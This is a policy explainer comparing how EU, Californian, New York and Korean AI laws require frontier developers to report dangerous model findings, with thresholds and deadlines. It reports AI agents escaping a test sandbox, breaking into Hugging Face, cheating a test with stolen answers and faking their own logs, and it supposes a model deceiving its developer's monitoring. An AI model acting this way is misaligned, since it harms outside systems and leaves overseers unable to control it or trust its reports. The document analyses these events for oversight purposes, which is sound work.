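# How AI developers report one dangerous finding to several governments

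## Why does one AI developer answer to several governments?

A company that trains a large AI model in California and sells access to it in Paris, New York and Seoul comes under four separately written AI laws: the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024; California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53); South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each requires, or will require, the company to give a government office some account of its models' dangers. One dangerous finding can therefore lead to several reports, on different terms, to offices in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

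These duties apply only to the companies that build the most capable models. The two US statutes call these companies frontier developers and identify them by the amount of computing used in training. The EU and Korean laws don't use the phrase, but they use the same kind of measure, so the term fits all four laws.

### What connects the company to each law

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the models behind chatbots can. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's recitals count access through an online interface as supply. The Act therefore covers the California company if it sells access to customers in Paris, even if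 it has no office in Europe and the model stays on servers in the United States.

The duty to report incidents applies to a narrower class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces this duty to Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of those models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations on numbers. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

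A company can be a frontier developer under SB 53 without selling a model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it. The definition also counts computing that the developer "intends to use", so it covers the company from the start of a sufficiently large training run, perhaps months before any customer sees the model.

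The definition has no geographical limit either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison of the two state laws, concludes from this that SB 53 may reach developers outside California. Whether it does makes no practical difference to a company that trains its models in the state, but the question remains open for a developer in London or Hangzhou.

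New York's amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate publishes it, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so the law covers a company that has customers in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of the company's headquarters does not decide whether the law applies. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can test it does not count as deployment in New York or California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, a form of registration that SB 53 does not require.

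The Korean statute applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it, according to the law firm Cooley. It imposes extra safety duties for the largest systems. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, lists three criteria for these systems: training compute above 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

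A foreign company with no address or office in Korea may also have to appoint a domestic representative, who is legally responsible there for government inquiries and safety reports. Any one of three conditions is enough:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year.

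These figures determine who must be accountable for the company in Seoul, but whether its models carry the extra safety duties depends on computing power, technology and likely impact.

### Thresholds, offices and starting dates

| Law | What brings the company in | Training compute | Receiving office | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | More than 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) | AI Office, European Commission | 2 August 2025 |
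| SB 53, California | Training a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | Effects on Korean users or markets | 10²⁶ operations, with two further criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) | 22 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Development, deployment or operation in the state | More than 10²⁶ operations | Department of Financial Services (DFS) | 1 January 2027 |

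The EU's threshold is a tenth of the other three. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall under the EU's presumption but not the other definitions. Using published estimates, Schwab and colleagues put the French developer Mistral AI below 10²⁶ operations, so a company of that size could have to report to the EU but not to California.

California and New York add a revenue test. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's law will require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, the events that both state laws make reportable. Only large developers will also have to publish a safety framework, register, and submit regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. Oddly, the clause on civil penalties names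 only large developers, so a smaller one would owe incident reports but wouldn't face that particular penalty for withholding them. Some press accounts, including Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, wrongly present the revenue test as a condition for the whole New York law.

The two states' thresholds match because New York changed its own. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which included California's revenue test, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The thresholds may diverge again, because from 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology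 must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it. A compute threshold has that advantage over one based on what the trained model can do.

In the EU and Korea, fines generally start later than the duties they enforce. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their providers by another year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date for SB 53, with no such delay. In Korea, MSIT is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The Korean fines are also small, at most 30 million won, or about $21,000.

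Developers seldom publish how much computing went into a model, so working out which companies fall under all four laws takes some inference. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as covered by SB 53, and The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York by 1 January 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell their models in Europe and Korea, so all three almost certainly fall under all four laws. Meta probably does too, depending on which models it offers in which markets. New York's office must publish the names of the large developers that have filed, which will settle the question for that state's law.

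### Finding, incident and report

A capability finding is evidence, usually from a test, that a model can do something dangerous, even if nobody has been harmed. Engineers have a capability finding if they watch a model write a working attack on software, on a machine cut off from the internet. An incident is a real-world event, such as a criminal later using the same model to shut down a hospital's computers. A report is the account of a finding or an incident that the company sends to an office. A finding may never lead to an incident, and either may go unreported because no law requires a report or because the company does not recognise that one does.

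The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions Schwab and colleagues adopt, similarly distinguishes a serious hazard, which could plausibly lead to serious harm, from a serious incident, in which death, grave damage to health or property, or comparable harm has occurred. Legislatures have followed this distinction only roughly. "Critical safety incident", the term in both US statutes, mostly covers events that harmed people or property, but it also covers one kind of deception by a model, even if it hurt no one. An event's label is therefore a poor guide to whether a law requires reporting it.

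A single event during a test can also be both evidence of what a model can do and an act against an outsider. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two developers published accounts of such events. During capability tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted without permission against real systems and people. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

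Some reports don't concern a particular event. Large developers send Cal OES periodic summaries of internal risk, and may send one even for a quarter in which nothing went wrong. Korea currently has only this general kind of report. Operators of the largest systems may have to report the results of their risk management to MSIT, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel for serious incidents in either the AI Basic Act or its enforcement decree. A draft notification that might partly fill the gap was still out for consultation when they wrote. MSIT therefore has the weakest claim of the four offices to hear about a particular dangerous event.

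### Two states, no treaty, and few imitators

The AI Office acts for the whole European Union, and MSIT is a national ministry. The other two recipients belong to US states, and neither began as an AI regulator. Cal OES coordinates California's response to emergencies and takes the reports through a portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. DFS supervises banks and insurers. New York has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within DFS to carry out the RAISE Act. DIGIT's first full-time employee had been appointed by September 2026, according to WRFA's local radio report *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

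The states passed their own laws because Congress had not acted. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* carries a statement in which Hochul similarly spoke of a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Illinois will join them at the start of 2027 with a comparable law, SB 315. But on 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The two US channels are therefore less secure than the statutes alone would suggest.

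No treaty links the four recipients. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for lesser agreements with foreign powers, so California could not sign a reporting treaty with the EU. The one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues found that it gives its parties no obligation directed at general-purpose models. A filing in one place also does not automatically count in another. The duties in New York's RAISE Act apply in addition to those under any other law, so a report to the EU does not by itself satisfy them.

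Most other governments have no comparable claim on the company. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them the EU, Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, as these stood on 30 July 2026. Eight imposed no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany imposed none of their own, but EU law supplies one there. Where duties existed, they tended to fall on banks, online platforms or public bodies. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty in force for model providers to report serious incidents.

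The survey leaves out the United States and China and counts only duties that actual harm triggers. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their spread, so the proportions do not carry over to the world. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which favours the EU, and used machine translation to help read the Korean texts. They are still unlikely to have missed a whole group of binding laws, since outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. If the Canadian or Swiss government wants to learn of a dangerous model, it has to rely on the developer's goodwill, on what the company publishes, or on another government that already knows.

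## Which findings must be reported, and to whom?

A test can convince a developer that its model is dangerous long before the model hurts anyone. None of the four laws clearly treats such a result as an incident. Their rules on incidents mostly cover harm that has already happened, so governments learn of these test results mainly from the documents that developers write about their models' risks.

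Three hypothetical findings show how the laws differ:

- In Finding A, a test shows that an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. It harms nobody.
- In Finding B, a model in ordinary use inside the company deceives the monitoring that its developer runs on it. It harms nobody.
- In Finding C, a model under test enters another company's computers and disrupts its service. It injures nobody.

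### The EU: serious incidents and Model Reports

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident, in words that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

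- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Even a grave danger has led to none of these outcomes if engineers notice it in time. The phrase "AI system" causes a smaller difficulty, because Article 55 regulates models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds software that lets people use it or lets it act. An AI agent on a test machine probably qualifies as a system.

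The Act uses the same definition in Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission published draft guidance on that duty in September 2025, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says it makes a previously abstract term more concrete. Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if the interference is both significant and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A model developer can reason from this guidance by analogy, but it does not govern Article 55.

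Companies that sign the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary July 2025 code on how to meet these duties, also commit to track, document, report and correct serious incidents across a model's whole lifecycle, not only after release, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But a breach is not in itself one of the Act's four outcomes, and the Code cannot add it to them because it is voluntary.

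Dangers that have not yet caused harm belong in the Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that signatories give the AI Office. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on models with systemic risk, commits signatories to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The Model Report presents the outcome, the company's methods and the conditions under which testers tried to make the model misbehave (Christoph, 2026, *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*).

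After release, a new finding can force the company to revise this document. Measure 7.6 of the chapter requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Such grounds include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training or new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
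- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- evidence that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

A finding about a model already on sale can oblige the company to write to the AI Office even if nothing has gone wrong. A finding about an unreleased model normally does not until the company prepares to sell it, unless the finding also casts doubt on a released model. For example, the tool that helped the new model break into software might also work with the old one.

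Signatories also send the AI Office a general account of how they manage risk, called a Framework in the Code. In it, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The AI Office can therefore receive a forecast of a dangerous capability before any test has detected it.

### California: four kinds of critical safety incident

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a frontier developer to report four kinds of event to Cal OES:

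- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

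A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

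These definitions leave large gaps. The theft of a model's weights would not alone be reportable if nobody was injured, however dangerous the model. An escaped model that destroyed $900 million worth of property would also fall outside the list if it injured nobody and had not deceived its developer. SB 53 separately requires developers to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when the event is already a critical safety incident.

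The legislature deliberately narrowed the list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, records that amendments addressing opponents' concerns had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The statute's opening findings still present incident reporting as a way for government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but its definition covers a new capability only if it has already caused harm or involved deception.

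Two other documents deal with risks that have not yet caused harm. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The internal-use summary is confidential, because the legislature dropped an earlier plan to make companies disclose those assessments publicly.

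The duty to send a summary applies only if the company has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip or weaken its assessments if they trigger reporting and the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 reduces that incentive by requiring a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Some incentive remains because the developer writes the framework itself.

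### New York: California's definition, with different machinery

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable events more broadly. They included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of a developer's controls. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't have to injure anyone.

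The March 2026 amendment repealed that article and replaced it, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new definition of a critical safety incident is identical to California's, according to Arnold and Llerena. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same conditions in the deception clause and the same duty to warn of imminent danger. New York also adopted California's internal-use summaries.

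MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an office within DFS will now administer the law instead of the Attorney General. Developers will have less time to report than in California. Morrison Foerster notes that the law explicitly exempts academic institutions, while California's SB 53 does not.

The new office will also have authority to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives Cal OES a much narrower power to adopt regulations that accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. New York could therefore be the first to explain officially what counts as a deceptive technique. It probably could not remove the injury requirements by rule, because they are in the statute.

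### South Korea: results of risk management

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires operators of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's lifecycle, and to maintain a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. They must submit the results to MSIT, but the Act does not require them to report any single finding.

Subordinate rules set out the law's details. The ministry published drafts of these rules in September 2025, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises them. The draft enforcement decree clarified the law's scope and thresholds. A draft safety notice set out how operators should manage risks and when they would have to submit results: on confirmation that the system falls under the duty, after a material change or new risk, after a serious incident, and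 every year after that.

If the ministry adopted those terms, Korea would require reports of both incidents and newly discovered risks. But the incident channel was still a proposal in mid-2026, so it is safer to read Article 32 as requiring only a general account of risk management.

### Three findings under four laws

This table covers a large developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells its models in all four places. The New York column describes the law as it applies from 1 January 2027.

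| Finding | EU AI Act | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | AI Basic Act, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an unreleased model can exploit unknown software flaws | Only in a periodic or pre-release document | Only in a periodic or pre-release document | Only in a periodic or pre-release document | Only in a periodic or pre-release document |
| B: a model in internal use deceives its developer's monitoring | Only in a periodic or pre-release document | Arguable | Arguable | Only in a periodic or pre-release document |
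| C: a model under test disrupts another company's service | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Only in a periodic or pre-release document |

No entry in the table is marked "must report." But if the service that failed in Finding C belonged to a hospital's supplier and a patient was harmed as a result, the developer would have to report it to Cal OES and, from 2027, also to DFS, as a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

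The assumptions about the company explain why "No duty" does not appear. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not owe California or New York an internal-use summary, and it can leave risk assessments out of its transparency report, so Finding A would create no duty for it in either state.

Finding A does not fit any of the incident definitions. The model did what its testers asked, so it did not malfunction. The EU definition covers outcomes caused "indirectly", but one of the listed outcomes must still occur, and the test led to none of them. In the two US states, the only clause that applies without actual harm requires deception, and the model did not deceive anyone.

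The AI Office would read about Finding A in the Model Report when the company was about to sell the model in the EU. In California and New York, the finding would appear in the transparency report at release, or earlier in an internal-use summary. Whether the summary would cover it is uncertain, because SB 53 does not define internal use and a company could argue that a model it only tests is not yet in use. In Korea, the finding would belong in the risk-management submission once the system affected Korean users or markets. If the company never used or sold the model after the test, the four offices might never learn of the finding.

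Two provisions could bring a pure capability finding to a government sooner or by another route, but neither requires a company to report it outside a risk document. Under Korea's draft notice, a new risk would trigger a submission, so MSIT would not have to wait for the annual one. That submission would still be a risk document, but a risk document can be prompt if a new finding triggers it rather than a fixed date. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee could use that protection to disclose Finding A, but doesn't have to.

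Finding B comes closest to requiring a report in the two US states. The model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, and did so in ordinary use rather than in an evaluation designed to provoke the behaviour. The remaining condition is that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that misreports how long a task took probably doesn't meet that condition, but one that hides an attempt to copy its own weights probably does. If the company decides the condition isn't met, the episode should still appear in its next internal-use summary, provided that the company's assessment covers the episode.

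Finding B is not a serious incident in the EU because it led to none of the outcomes that define one. The Next Web similarly notes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. If the model or a similar one is already on the market, the deception could count as a near miss and require an update to the Model Report. Korea's entry is based on the general duty in Article 32, under which the company would describe the problem and its response.

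Finding C is "arguable" in the EU and both US states, but for different reasons. In the EU, it is unclear whether the rules cover an unreleased model or this kind of damage. Under the US laws, the answer depends on injury and deception. In Korea, the break-in would appear in the risk-management results, and the draft notice would also require a separate report if the break-in amounted to a serious incident.

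### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

Finding C closely resembles the case that made this question urgent. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released.

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models starts from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on models that have not yet been placed on the market or put into service. The duties in Article 55 also apply only once a provider places a model on the market. On this reading, providers have no duty to report incidents involving an unreleased model, whatever it does. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the research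 exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, says it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This definition fits such an escape poorly, since OpenAI planned no trial on Hugging Face's servers.

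Opponents of a broad exemption rely instead on its purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The text partly supports him. Article 2(8) exempts testing activity, and an attack on a stranger's servers is hard to describe as part of a test. Under Recital 115, a provider should also report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". A recital cannot override an article, but a court can use it to interpret one.

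The Commission has taken a third position, telling MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might itself count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A possible basis is Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model from the Act's duties only if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

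This argument could apply to almost any safety test, since a company could hardly sell an advanced model responsibly without testing it first. If being essential to the eventual product made a test a market placement, the exemption for testing would cover very little. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said the Commission's case-by-case answer did not provide enough legal certainty. In his view, the Act would need amending if the exemption did cover models that escape.

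Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the AI Act required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported, but may not require the same for future incidents. Both could be true because the agents Arnold and Llerena describe were built on two models, an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for pre-market testing could not cover its part in the attack. The exemption might still cover a later break-in that involved only an unreleased model.

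Even if the Act applies, the break-in is reportable only if it led to one of the four outcomes. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say it arguably did not, since it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch for this reading, but Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable.

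The property outcome is the most open to dispute, because it is unclear whether a compromised server and the cost of cleaning it up amount to serious harm to property. The rights outcome would need evidence about personal data and, under the draft guidance for high-risk systems, evidence of large-scale interference. Fischer and Presta acknowledge that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but note that it is not binding. A company that has signed the Code has made a commitment on cybersecurity breaches, so reporting is the natural course, whatever a court might later decide about the statute.

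Companies' reports don't settle what the law requires either. OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face, but a cautious company may report an event that it thinks the law does not cover, and the Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to The Next Web, nobody explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting when it filed an EU incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. The AI Office has since demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Commission may have to commit to an interpretation.

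### Why a break-in can fall outside California's law

SB 53 does not exempt unreleased models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The obstacle in the Hugging Face case was the kind of harm.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena checked the break-in against each clause. They ruled out the three clauses that require actual harm, because the attack had injured nobody and caused financial losses far below $1 billion. That left the deception clause, and they found something to dispute in each of its conditions.

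One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but they might just have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

The clause also excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. This exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the evaluation was designed to provoke deception, still less an attack on a real company, so they consider it arguably outside the exclusion.

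They regard increased catastrophic risk as the hardest condition to satisfy. An attack with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in was a small-scale example of both. Deciding whether it demonstrates a materially higher risk of the same thing on a large scale requires technical judgement, and the statute provides no test.

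Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow spoke before METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation later that month. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which developers rely on to see what their agents are doing. If the agents did this to mislead OpenAI, the case that they deceived their developer is considerably stronger than it was in July. The question of catastrophic risk would remain, and an official's remark at a hearing does not bind a court or the Attorney General, who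 enforces the statute. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta still judged that no break-out had clearly met the definition in the state laws.

Earlier drafts in California and New York would more easily have covered the incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Like New York's text of June 2025, SB 1047 counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. People could still have disputed whether the behaviour increased that risk, but it would not have had to involve deception or injury.

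GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the deception clause, a developer doesn't have to report to the state until it has established that its model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe has risen. Often only an investigation could establish either, and the state has little reason to begin one without a report.

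## When does each government learn of the finding?

Reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start to run. The time allowed for a first report on an incident ranges from 24 hours in South Korea's draft rules to 15 days in California. The starting point can matter almost as much as the length, because a developer rarely understands a finding on the day it appears. Engineers notice something odd in a log, investigate, and decide a week or two later what the model did. One deadline may run from the odd log entry and another from the decision.

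### The deadlines

New York's reporting periods apply from 1 January 2027. Korea's come from guidelines that do not bind companies and from a notice that was still a draft on 24 August 2026.

| Recipient | Document | Time allowed | Clock start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | First report: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| AI Office | First report: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
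| AI Office | First report: death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| AI Office | First report: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| AI Office | Updated Model Report | 5 business days | Confirmation of the update |
| Cal OES | Critical safety incident report | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
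| DFS | Critical safety incident report | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| An appropriate authority (California and New York) | Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger |
| Cal OES and DFS | Internal-use summary | Every 3 months, or another schedule | The calendar |
| MSIT | First incident report (draft) | 24 hours | Awareness of the incident |
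| MSIT | Safety documents for a newly covered model (guidelines) | 3 months | Determination that the duties apply |
| MSIT | Submission on a new risk (guidelines) | 1 month | Discovery of the risk |

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. These deadlines depend on the harm and apply "save in exceptional circumstances". They are presumably in calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere.

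The first report under the Code can be incomplete. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, and notes what the company does not yet know. The root cause analysis can come later. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code does not limit how long an incident may remain unresolved, so there is no fixed date by which the company must send the final report. The Commission's reporting template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out.

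The timing of Model Report updates is much looser. A company should finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the reasons for it. The five business days start only when the company confirms the finished update. To ease a model's launch, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided that the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. But a company that deliberately changes a model must complete the update before it offers the changed version. A company must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

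The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments in force since 27 July 2026, appears not to have changed this schedule. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned certain AI-generated sexual imagery. Neither change concerns incident reports under Article 55.

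In California, a developer can give the 24-hour warning to a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction instead of Cal OES. It could therefore warn the police on the first day and report to Cal OES two weeks later. It may amend that report when it learns more, but SB 53 does not require a follow-up.

The two states also differ on the schedule for the internal-use summary. In California, a large developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York, DFS will have to agree to the alternative, according to the statutory text reproduced by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

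Governor Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report, and only for incidents that had definitively taken place (City & State, 2025). In negotiations, legislative leaders shortened New York's limit to 72 hours and extended the duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. New York and California cover the same reportable events, but their time limits start at different points. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) does not mention this difference, describing the two states' reporting criteria as the same apart from the time limit.

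California and New York may eventually accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own deadlines if it is substantially equivalent or stricter, but none existed when Davis Polk wrote in May 2026. Developers that use such a standard would have to send New York's DFS a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. In California, a federal standard can qualify even if it does not require any report to the state.

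South Korea has shortened its proposed deadline for reporting serious incidents. The ministry's draft of September 2025 allowed seven days, according to Baker Botts. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the later guidelines call for a first report within 24 hours, one on the initial response within seven days and one on the resolution within 15 days.

The draft notice would make those three steps binding. Its terms appear in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The seven-day and 15-day deadlines would both run from the first report, so a company that reported early would also have to meet them earlier. BSA asked MSIT to postpone the notice until a review of the whole Act is complete.

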